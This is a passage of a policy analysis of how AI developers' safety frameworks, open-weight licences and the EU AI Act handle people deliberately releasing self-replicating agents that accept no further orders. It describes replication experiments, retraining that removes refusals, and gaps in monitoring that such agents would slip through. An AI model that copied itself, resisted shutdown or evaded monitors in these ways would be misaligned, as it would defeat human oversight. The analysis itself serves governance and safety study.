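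Anthropic has also raised the level of harm that its framework is meant to address. In 2023 the framework defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2026 policy refers to "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A self-sustaining agent would fall far below either standard unless it made very many copies of itself or became very capable.

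The further changes announced so far concern how fast companies develop AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October roadmap included plans for a new framework on the pace of research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei writes that whether "we lose control of a model" depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. These are all the developer's decisions, and in the hosted case the customer may destroy the passwords even if the developer has made every one of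 them well.

### OpenAI's research category

OpenAI adopted its first Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), split up the earlier model autonomy category. AI self-improvement became one of three "tracked" categories, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities. Autonomous replication and adaptation became a "research" category.

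OpenAI tests its models in each tracked category and sets two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. For a research category, OpenAI promises to develop the threat model, improve its methods of measurement and share summaries of its findings where feasible. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can recommend changes. For replication, which is a research category, the only response OpenAI lists is to make it a tracked category.

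OpenAI's definition of replication covers deliberate release more clearly than anything in Anthropic's policies. It refers to a model's ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown and acquire resources, "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative". This wording at least implies a person who gives the instruction, and it applies whether or not the model would have done these things unprompted.

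Two other conditions greatly narrow the definition. The model must be able to commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it must be able to do so without relying on capabilities that belong to a tracked category. An agent that spreads by breaking into computers, like those in the Palisade experiment, would fall under cybersecurity, which has thresholds and safeguards. An agent that spreads by renting servers could only belong to the research category, and it probably wouldn't qualify there because it breaks no laws.

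OpenAI demoted replication because its threat models for this capability were not yet mature enough. It tracks a capability only if it can identify a plausible route to severe harm, can measure the capability, and considers the outcome new compared with what existing tools (such as those of about 2021) made possible. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Deliberate release does well on some of these criteria. Several groups have built tests of replication, and the worms of 2021 could not work out for themselves how to enter an unfamiliar machine. It is still unclear whether anyone could remedy the harm. The main obstacle is severity, because an agent that earns its server fees from freelance work is unlikely to kill thousands of people, and any harm it does would probably build up slowly. OpenAI's criteria would leave out such an agent even if it were certain to appear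 and very hard to remove.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects to this approach in general, because a framework that applies only to named and measurable dangers offers no protection against the others. A company does have to choose what to test, and a list of every conceivable danger would be useless. But in this case OpenAI had already identified and defined the danger, and it still had not committed to act at any particular level.

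### The revision of August 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, it linked its new safeguards to that finding and to the Hugging Face incident in July.

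OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds it had mostly drafted in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the meantime, it expanded its monitoring of models during development. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring takes about 20% extra computing.

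The old framework was least specific about the Critical capability level, which Astra was approaching. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical summary of version 2, had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. The framework required the company to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

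On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold, and described stronger safeguards for releasing it. OpenAI made this judgment under its April 2025 framework, which it was planning to replace. Until a new version takes effect, OpenAI should be held to the promises in the April 2025 text, which include no threshold for replication.

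The rating covers part of the problem indirectly. OpenAI says that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Such a model could presumably take over machines to run on, so the cybersecurity safeguards also make that form of self-replication harder. They would not obviously hinder a customer whose agent pays for its servers.

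### Was the demotion justified?

The best argument for demoting replication is that copying isn't harmful in itself. If a model is bad at hacking and knows nothing useful about weapons, its copies can do little more than annoy people and use up computing power. A model with such abilities will cross another threshold first, so the developer will already have strengthened its safeguards. Astra, for example, triggered OpenAI's strictest category through cybersecurity.

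The worm that Guan and colleagues built suggests that a good harness can enable a model to replicate before the model crosses the thresholds for other dangers. The worm ran on a small open model and depended heavily on its harness. The test network, however, was too artificial to prove that small models could spread in the wild.

Even if a model reaches the other thresholds first, each one triggers safeguards designed for its own danger. A company filters requests about biology when the model reaches the biological threshold, and requests about hacking when it reaches the cybersecurity threshold. Neither filter would detect an instruction to keep running and ignore future orders.

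Anthropic's explanation justifies a smaller change than the one it eventually made. If replication at the level it first considered was too weak to justify ASL-3, it could have set a higher threshold, such as the real-world replication in its ASL-4 sketch. Deferring that decision seemed reasonable in October 2024, and the checkpoint kept the question open. The February 2026 rewrite closed it, even though replication ability had risen steeply in the UK institute's tests by 2025.

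The table compares the texts. The last column shows whether each one mentions a human who would cause the release.

| Framework | Replication threshold | What it triggers | Whom it binds | Human who releases the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Passing half of a set of replication tasks | Security against theft, tests and monitoring for catastrophic misuse, and a pause if these are not ready | Anthropic and, by contract, its distribution partners | Only someone running a stolen model |
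| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | None. A checkpoint for software tasks mentions replication as an example | More testing and progress toward stronger security | Anthropic | Not in the checkpoint |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | None | Nothing specific to replication | Anthropic | Someone who directs an AI toward sabotage, and malicious insiders |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | None. Replication is a research category | Research, review and possible promotion to a tracked category | OpenAI | Implied by "explicitly instructed" |

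None of these frameworks binds the launcher. They reach a customer only through the terms on which the developer sells access.

### When a customer launches the agent

Those terms are in the usage policy, which a customer accepts to use the model. In 2023 Anthropic committed to keeping and enforcing a policy that restricted, at a minimum, catastrophic and other high-harm uses. It could restrict a customer's access if extreme misuse emerged. For ASL-3 models, it also committed to working with law enforcement or national security authorities in the most serious cases and to keeping 30 days of records to help in an emergency.

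By 2025, the examples of forbidden use in Anthropic's framework were spreading misinformation, inciting violence or hatred, and engaging in fraud or abuse. These are all harms a customer might cause with the model, and they do not include leaving an agent without anyone able to stop it.

The customer in the hosted case has asked for none of the listed things. Her agent might later break the rules, for example by opening an account under an invented identity, and Anthropic could then close her own account for fraud. But the company would be reacting to the fraud, and a more honest agent could run for months without giving Anthropic a reason to act.

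Detection has the same limitation. In October 2024 Anthropic described four layers of planned ASL-3 protections for hosted models. Access controls would adjust the safeguards to the type of customer. Classifiers, smaller models trained to spot harmful content, would check requests and answers in real time. Slower monitoring would examine suspicious exchanges in more depth, and a response team would deal with newly discovered ways around the safeguards. Anthropic designed these layers mainly to stop the models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

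Such a system would find little to flag in a released agent's individual requests. The agent might ask the model to translate a brochure in one request and send an invoice in the next. The signs of release would be in the overall pattern: an opening instruction to accept no further orders, weeks of activity with no human message, and new copies working from the same notes. A company that receives and logs every request could look for this pattern, and the slower monitoring layer would be a natural place to do so, but the current thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI don't require them to. False alarms would also be common, since many legitimate agents run for long periods without human messages, and the company can't tell whether their owners still have the passwords.

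OpenAI bases its safeguards for customers on its tracked categories. A model rated High in cybersecurity or in biological and chemical capabilities needs protections against misuse before the company offers it to outsiders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the goal for external deployment as protection against both misuse and misalignment at scale. Including misalignment makes this goal broader than the April 2025 thresholds, and it could help if it means monitoring how agents behave as well as what customers ask for. But an agent that follows its owner's instruction to keep running is not misaligned in the usual sense.

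A usage rule could deal with the customer more directly by requiring anyone who runs an agent on the company's model to keep a working means of stopping it and to name a person who will answer messages about it. Destroying the passwords would then break the rule, whatever the agent did afterwards. The company could check compliance by occasionally writing to the named person. A dishonest customer could still pretend to be in control, but many of the people likely to release an agent, such as hobbyists and experimenters, might not bother to lie.

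OpenAI has accepted in general that customers should have duties of their own. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers, hosting services, deployers and users "to secure the systems they control". This proposal is about cybersecurity, and its wording fits deliberate release poorly, because someone who releases an agent could argue that they no longer control it. A duty not to give up control in the first place would avoid this problem.

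A developer can most surely prevent customers from releasing agents on a model by withholding the model. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. While the pause lasts, the customer in the hosted case cannot use the most capable future systems, but she can still start her agent on a model that is already on sale.

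### When the launch comes from inside the company

Anthropic's framework offers better protection against an engineer acting alone. In 2023 the company promised to give access to model weights only to employees whose jobs required it, and to run a programme for detecting insider threats. In October 2024 it also planned to require several people to authorize access to weights, make that access temporary, and plant fake weights to catch anyone looking for the real ones. These measures would hinder an engineer who wanted to free a model out of sympathy as much as they would hinder a spy.

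In May 2025, however, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard must withstand. For weapons, it reasoned that the danger comes from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that the few employees capable of stealing one would add little to the risk. For automated AI research, it was concerned about sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't require theft.

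This reasoning may well be right for those two dangers, but it doesn't apply to deliberate release, because one employee who takes the weights and starts one agent is enough. Anthropic did not have to consider this when it wrote the exclusion, because replication was no longer a threshold by then.

The 2026 policy takes insiders more seriously, but at a later stage. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use their models to cause catastrophic harm. It says the controls should apply to everyone up to the chief executive, include an internal usage policy, and account for tools with fewer restrictions than the public products. This is the best description of the developer case in any of these texts, but it is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot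 promise to follow it alone.

It also applies only once a company finds that its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that automation has plausibly helped to double the rate of AI progress. A model might be able to keep itself running on a rented server long before either happens.

Anthropic's plan for this stage is an "eyes on everything" system, which would log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by humans and AI systems. If this works, it could catch an engineer preparing a release. It would be less useful after the release, because an agent running on outside servers would no longer appear in the company's logs.

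OpenAI's framework leaves a different gap. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. An agent that one engineer starts in secret is not large-scale use, although security controls on the weights might still stop it. For a Critical model such as Astra, OpenAI requires safeguards during development whether or not it plans to release the model, so it must contain the model from the start. The monitoring it added in August 2026 serves the same purpose. In both cases the duty depends on the model's skill at hacking.

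If management approves the launch, the frameworks set out a procedure but don't clearly prohibit the release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of its framework, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust have to approve a risk report only when the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks. At OpenAI, the company's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

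Publishing risk reports might discourage a reckless launch, but the reports would probably come too late to prevent one. Anthropic publishes them every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. A self-sustaining agent built on an older model would not trigger that analysis.

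Employees who objected could use Anthropic's anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the policy, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. But they would first have to identify a breach, and launching an agent that nobody can stop would not clearly violate version 3.4 if executives had assessed the risk, judged it low and approved the experiment.

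## Who is responsible once a model's weights are public?

Anthropic and OpenAI can cut off a customer's agent, but a company that publishes a model's weights cannot cut off an agent that someone runs on a downloaded copy. Any responsibility the company has for that agent must therefore come from its earlier decision to publish.

### What publication ends

Once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the model, monitor its use or close anyone's account. Before publishing the weights, it can train the model to refuse certain requests, but those refusals may not last.

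OpenAI published two open-weights models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain them, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tested such retraining in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They trained the larger model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They also point out that people have posted "uncensored" versions of many open models, so the man in the open-weights case might not need to retrain a model himself.

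One of OpenAI's safeguards could help someone who deliberately releases an autonomous agent. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to give the system message, which comes from whoever runs the model, priority over anything a user types later. This lets a company that offers the model hold its customers to its rules. But someone who releases an agent with "accept no further orders" in the system message gets the same protection against anyone who later asks it to stop. The protection is imperfect. The larger gpt-oss model followed the system message 78% of the time when a user's message was designed to make it say a forbidden phrase, compared with 92% for o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model.

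The libraries that distribute the weights still have a little control. Air and colleagues found that some of their agents downloaded the model from Hugging Face when setting up a copy, although nobody had suggested it. Removing the model from the library would have slowed those agents. In most successful runs, however, the agent copied the weights from its own machine, and the new copy needed nothing from outside.

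The developer's last chance to prevent releases that use the model is therefore when it decides whether to publish the weights. Companies sometimes decide against publishing. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wanted to be careful about which models the company opened. According to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026), Meta published a model called Muse Spark Open in October 2026 but kept a more advanced one, Muse Wonder, closed for security and performance reasons.

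### What OpenAI tested before publishing gpt-oss

OpenAI first checked the larger model as it would be published and found it below the High threshold in all three tracked categories of its Preparedness Framework. It then retrained the model as an attacker might. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not have built such a model from scratch.

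OpenAI made one version of the model as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. For biology, it trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist data. For hacking, it used "capture the flag" exercises, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. Overall, the retrained versions performed worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which was itself below OpenAI's "High" capability level in both areas. No model completed a full attack on any of five simulated networks, even with hints. METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method, and OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations.

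The model card reports no tests of self-replication, earning money or running unsupervised for long periods. This is consistent with the framework, in which OpenAI had promised only to study replication. The tests on simulated networks offer some reassurance that gpt-oss could not have spread by breaking into well-run systems in 2025, but they don't address the case where someone deliberately launches it on rented servers.

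OpenAI also did no adversarial retraining for AI self-improvement, the tracked category with the most tests of independent work. Wallace and colleagues considered the model far from High capability in this category and thought a little more training was unlikely to improve it much. They may be right about training, but the worm built by Guan and colleagues got much of its ability from a better harness, which an attacker can add without any training.

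In other ways gpt-oss would suit a launcher well. OpenAI designed it for agents that use tools. The larger model takes up about 65 gigabytes, little more than half the size of the largest model that Palisade's agents copied, and runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip. The smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's worst-case method would have worked for replication too. OpenAI could have retrained the model to copy itself and manage accounts, given it a good harness, and seen how long it lasted.

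### What Meta's policy requires

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which took effect in April 2026, has a similar rule for open models. If Meta might publish a model's weights, it must consider people who can train the model further, and it trains the model in risky subjects to estimate its maximum capabilities. When Meta announced the policy, it said the standards would apply to both its open and closed frontier models.

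Meta's policy has thresholds for loss of control, but they don't count "autonomous replication", which Meta lists among its emerging concerns and considers too poorly understood to measure. The thresholds cover losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. In the monitoring scenarios, an AI disables its monitor or hides its behaviour from the monitor, whereas someone who releases an agent on purpose can run it without one.

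Meta also assumes that loss of control might be about equally likely with any type of deployment, including use inside the company, whereas it expects cyberattacks and weapons to come mainly from people misusing a model. The assumption about loss of control is reasonable for a system that escapes, since that could happen anywhere, but not for deliberate release, because anyone with the right hardware can launch an agent once its weights are public. Meta comes closest to this problem in another emerging concern, in which a human first directs an AI and then leaves it without meaningful oversight. But that scenario is about AI controlling physical machines, such as swarms of drones, to cause injury or destruction.

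The April revision also changed what happens when a model reaches the High threshold. The old instruction was "Do not release", and the new one is "Deploy with mitigations", provided that the mitigations reduce the risk to moderate. For open weights, the difference should be small if Meta applies its test strictly, because the mitigations have to work even after users retrain the model, and refusals don't meet that requirement. But Meta may accept weaker evidence when it is keen to publish.

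In October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open under a newer policy, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports extra safety training, strong safeguards in every category measured, and results that met the framework's conditions for release. The announcement doesn't name the categories or mention replication. It promotes the model's skill at long, multi-step tasks, which a self-sustaining agent would need.

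Meta adds that the model can run on two Apple desktop computers, so someone launching an agent would not need a hosting company. But they could unplug the agent while it ran only in their home, and they would not have fully released it until it had a copy somewhere else. Making that copy would be slow, because the model is large enough to need two machines with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each.

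### What Chinese developers publish

Many of the leading open models are Chinese. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three of them: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The companies' 2025 technical reports on the R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 families mostly covered training methods and benchmark scores, and none described a test of self-replication.

Outsiders have since supplied some of this evidence. Palisade tested newer Qwen models, and Anthropic's researchers tested GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. But these models were already public, so a bad result could no longer affect the decision to publish them. The evidence can still help hosting companies and the developers of later models.

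### What open licences forbid

The licences for OpenAI's gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1 do not forbid deliberate release. OpenAI and Alibaba used Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, and DeepSeek used the similar MIT licence. Both licences let people use and alter the model for any purpose as long as they keep the required notices. OpenAI also published a short usage policy that requires users to obey the law. The man in the open-weights case asks for nothing illegal, so he could comply with all of these terms while giving up control of his agent.

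Meta says its Muse Model License has limited commercial terms that let many developers use the model for free. Such terms determine who must pay. To prevent deliberate release, a licence would need a different clause, such as one requiring anyone who runs the model as an agent to keep a working way to stop it.

Even with that clause, the licence would be hard to enforce. Normally only the publisher can enforce a licence, and it would first have to discover that the agent existed, work out which model it ran on and find the person who launched it. A library may have a record of who downloaded the weights, but the launcher could have got them from someone else. If the publisher won in court, the launcher would lose the right to use the model and perhaps owe damages, but the agent would keep running.

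A clause like this would work better on companies with a reputation and a business to protect. Meta names several firms that offer Muse Spark Open to customers over the internet, including Together AI, Fireworks and Baseten. A licence could require them to pass the rule on to their customers and enforce it by suspending accounts. The rule would cover a less determined launcher who preferred the convenience of a hosted service, though not the man who rents servers and runs the model himself.

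### The case for holding the publisher responsible

A publisher can foresee deliberate release even if it can't tell who will attempt it. OpenAI expected attackers to retrain gpt-oss. Air and colleagues name the deliberate deployment of self-replicating agents as one of the two threats their results are relevant to. If many thousands of people download a capable model, the publisher should expect some of them to try to set it running on its own.

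The decision to publish is also irreversible and unusually easy to control. One company makes it, and its staff know the model and can test it. After publication, preventing someone from releasing an autonomous AI means monitoring a very large number of computers. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes only a few. He concludes that governments should aim to control training, because controlling use afterwards would be far harder.

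Lawmakers have accepted this reasoning in part. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed duties on developers before release. Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the EU's exemption for open-source models "stops exactly where frontier models start".

The best reply is that one publisher's restraint achieves little if others keep publishing weights. Open models are close behind the best closed ones, so a company that withholds its weights may see a comparable model published within a year. Zuckerberg makes a related point about governments. According to Fortune (2026), he said that restricting access to foreign open models would not be "an effective solution" and that American open models should instead be the best in the world.

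Withholding a model may only cause a delay, but a delay of some months has some value if hosting companies use it to prepare. It also gives the developer time to run tests that would no longer be useful for this purpose after publication.

### The case for holding the user responsible

The man in the open-weights case chose every step of the launch and could have stopped at any point. Most people would blame him more than a company that published a general-purpose tool and never heard of him, and that seems right. But he can be fully responsible for the launch while the company is responsible for failing to test what it published, because blame isn't a fixed quantity to divide between them. Blaming him also does little for prevention if nobody can find him.

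Open weights also have benefits that would be lost under a strict rule against publication. Without open models to experiment on, Palisade, Guan and colleagues, and other outsiders would know much less about this danger. Meta argues that models good at finding security flaws can help defenders repair them. The usual answer is that a developer can give vetted researchers and defenders access without publishing the weights, an option Meta's own policy includes. This would serve security firms fairly well, but the developer would decide which researchers could scrutinize its models.

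Zuckerberg, in *The Future is for Everyone*, makes a broader case for distributing powerful AI widely. He considers concentrated control dangerous in itself and calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety". Platformer, a technology newsletter, observes that his policy proposals closely match Meta's commercial interests, which is a reason for caution about his motives but doesn't make his argument wrong. The argument is weak as a defence of deliberate release because Zuckerberg wants to give people power to pursue their own aims. Nobody controls an agent that accepts no orders, so it does nothing to balance one person's power against another's.

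### Dangerous models and autonomous models

How much the publisher should have worried also depends on what the model can do. Barnett treats releasing a dangerous model and releasing an autonomous one as separate problems. He calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it can directly cause catastrophic harm, can substantially help build a system that does, or could be modified to do either. Publishing its weights is bad because it lets people use these abilities. An autonomous model is one that can obtain computing power, copy itself and adapt to attempts to shut it down. Barnett notes that some autonomous systems might spread widely and still be far from able to cause large-scale harm.

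He rates both kinds of release as almost impossible to reverse. People keep copies of published weights, and nobody can verify that they have deleted them. If only a small group had the weights, authorities might stop further spread but could hardly prove that no other copies existed. An autonomous system, by contrast, makes new copies of itself. If it were also catastrophically dangerous, even extreme measures such as shutting down the global internet might fail to stop it.

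Barnett's chart of how one problem leads to another shows that developing a dangerous model could lead to the publication of its weights or the release of an autonomous system. The chart shows no link from the first kind of release to the second, but publishing weights can lead to the deliberate release of an autonomous system, because a person can download the weights and launch the agent.

The distinction matters for publishers because their tests focus on the first problem. A company can correctly find that a model offers little help with weapons or serious hacking, publish it, and still enable someone to start an agent that nobody can remove. If that agent only sells translations, the harm may be small, and a ban on publishing the model would be hard to justify. A duty to test for replication and to tell hosting companies what to look for would be much less burdensome.

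### How much does one more model add?

Publishers often defend a release by comparing it with models that are already public. OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models and concluded that it would not. Wallace and colleagues gave such comparisons more weight than in OpenAI's earlier releases because the company could do little after publication. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that Meta also wanted to ensure its open versions did not add new levels of safety risk.

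The same comparison is possible for deliberate release. Suppose that $N_0$ people would try to release an agent with the models already available, and that each has a chance $p_0$ of producing one that lasts. After another model comes out, the figures become $N_1$ and $p_1$. The expected number of lasting agents changes by

$$N_1p_1 - N_0p_0 = N_0(p_1-p_0) + (N_1-N_0)p_1$$

The first term on the right covers people who would have tried anyway and now have a better model. The second covers people who try only because of the new model, perhaps because it runs on a computer they already own. If the new model is no more capable and no easier to use than an existing one, both terms are zero.

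Palisade's tests allow a rough calculation for agents that spread by breaking into other machines. The table leaves out refusals, since the person launching an agent can remove them, and assumes ten independent tries with the best model available. Each row adds one model to those already public.

| Latest model published | Best success rate per try | Chance of a copy in ten tries | Added by this model |
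|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0% | 0% | none |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 19% | 88% | 88 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 98% | 10 points |
| Another model equal to Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 98% | none |

The targets were easy and the samples small, so the exact figures mean little. But the pattern supports the publishers' argument that once a capable model is public, another of the same quality adds almost nothing for a persistent launcher. It also shows why the first capable model deserves the most scrutiny. If Alibaba had withheld the 122B model, Qwen3.6-27B would have added 98 points instead of 10, so how dangerous a release looks depends on which models are already public.

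The comparison becomes a problem when every company uses it. While OpenAI was testing gpt-oss, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI added them to the models it compared. Their biological abilities were close enough to those of gpt-oss that it no longer looked like a significant advance. Once published, gpt-oss became part of the comparison for the next developer. If ten publishers in a row each raise the chance of a lasting agent by five percentage points, each can call its own contribution small, although together they have raised it by fifty.

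Meta's revised policy partly avoids this. The test used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which a model with close rivals could hardly fail. The main test is now whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one, meaning that it is a material factor, so the existence of similar models is a weaker excuse. However, Meta has not applied the new test to replication, which its thresholds do not cover.

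The man in the open-weights case rents his servers, so his agent doesn't have to break into anything. Pan and colleagues measured a 70% success rate for an older open model in these easier conditions. At that rate, three independent tries give a 97% chance of at least one copy. So for copying alone, one more published model adds very little to what he could already do.

A new model could make a much larger difference to whether the agent earns enough to pay its bills and keeps its accounts open. Nobody has measured this well for existing models, so nobody can say how much Muse Spark Open adds. Meta calls it the most capable American open model, but a Chinese model may already have been as good for this purpose. To find out, a developer could give its new model and the best existing open model the same harness, small budget and servers, in a setting the developer can shut down, and compare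 how long each agent keeps running. Until a developer has done this, it has no good basis for claiming that its model adds nothing to the risk of deliberate release.

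## What must the provider of a model do under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is a law, so companies can't change it as they can their own safety frameworks. It places duties on the provider of a model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. These duties apply whether or not the provider charges for the model or has an office in Europe. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, and EU guidance lists loss of control as one of these risks.

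The Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are working products such as a chatbot or a hiring tool, and for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which people build into systems. The European Commission explains in its published Q&A on the Act that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. An agent is normally a system with a general-purpose model inside it, so both sets of rules can apply. The rules for systems may apply to the person who launches the agent, but the rules for models bind only the model's provider.

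### Which models pose systemic risk?

Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than the amount of computation suggests, but generally cannot argue that safeguards have removed the risk.

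This threshold probably misses some models that can already copy themselves. A common estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training data. Qwen3.6-27B, the open model that copied itself across four rented machines in the Palisade experiment, has 27 billion weights. It would reach $10^{25}$ operations only after training on about 62 trillion tokens. Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its earlier Qwen3 family, which for a model of this size gives about $5.8 \times 10^{24}$, a little over half the threshold.

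Later training by the same provider adds to the total, and so does the compute used to generate private synthetic data. But if the provider trains a small model on a larger model's output, it doesn't have to count the compute used to train the larger model. A small model can therefore gain some of a large model's skill and stay below the threshold.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but only if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Autonomy and tool use can be decisive. The Act also defines systemic risk as risk specific to such high-impact capabilities, so as small models get better at copying themselves, a provider can more easily argue that the danger of replication isn't specific to the most advanced models.

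### What Article 55 requires

Under Article 55, the provider of a systemic-risk model must:

- evaluate it, including by testing it as an adversary would,
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from its development, release or use,
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models,
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and leaks.

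These duties are broad, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A provider that doesn't follow it must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The part of the Code on Article 55, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, requires companies that sign it to always analyse four risks: loss of control, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

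For each risk, a signatory to the Code writes scenarios, works out the steps that could lead to harm, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It also sets measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI's April 2025 framework commits the company only to studying replication and sets no such tiers for it. But the Code doesn't require a tier specifically for replication, and a company could build its loss-of-control tiers around the ability to automate AI research.

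The scenarios largely determine the tests. Signatories must draw at least as much ability out of the model as the misusers in their scenarios could, and must test it with the kind of harness they expect people to use. A company that imagines a model stealing its own weights will test whether the model can break out of a data centre, while one that imagines a customer giving an agent a wallet and leaving it unsupervised will test whether the model can rent a server and keep its accounts open. The choice of tests therefore depends heavily on whether "loss of control" includes what that customer does.

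### Losing control or giving it away

The safety chapter defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its list of possible causes includes misalignment, deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in goals, and power-seeking.

The definition can cover deliberate release because it describes an outcome and doesn't require that outcome to be accidental. The list includes self-replication without requiring that the model began it unprompted, and the words "may emerge" leave room for other causes. A separate, expressly open-ended list of risk sources includes several that depend on people: how a company distributes its model, how much human oversight there is, how easily an adversary can remove the guardrails, and "inappropriate use of the model". The glossary defines "use" to include use by people other than the signatory.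 Signatories also agree to read the whole chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

On the opposite reading, the definition excludes deliberate release. People usually "lose" something they wanted to keep, so a man who destroys his passwords has given control away. The definition also names only traits or actions of a model as causes. The definitions of weapons risk and cyber risk mention "malicious actors", so the drafters named human wrongdoers when they had them in mind.

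Recital 110 of the Act partly supports each side. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help in interpreting a law but impose no duties, and the Code's drafters took this one into account when they chose the four risks. It lists the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'", again without specifying who gave the order. But it also distinguishes "intentional misuse" from "unintended issues of control". Someone who tells an agent to accept no further orders intends the loss of control but may intend no misuse, so neither phrase clearly covers the case.

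The words "a model" are a problem for both readings. Once a company publishes weights, nobody can reliably change or shut down every copy. Read literally, the definition would make publication a loss of control, yet the chapter plainly allows it. If the company hosts the model instead, it can still shut the model down even when a customer can no longer stop her agent, so the literal definition would find no loss of control. The definition works better if it refers to particular running copies and the people who need to stop them.

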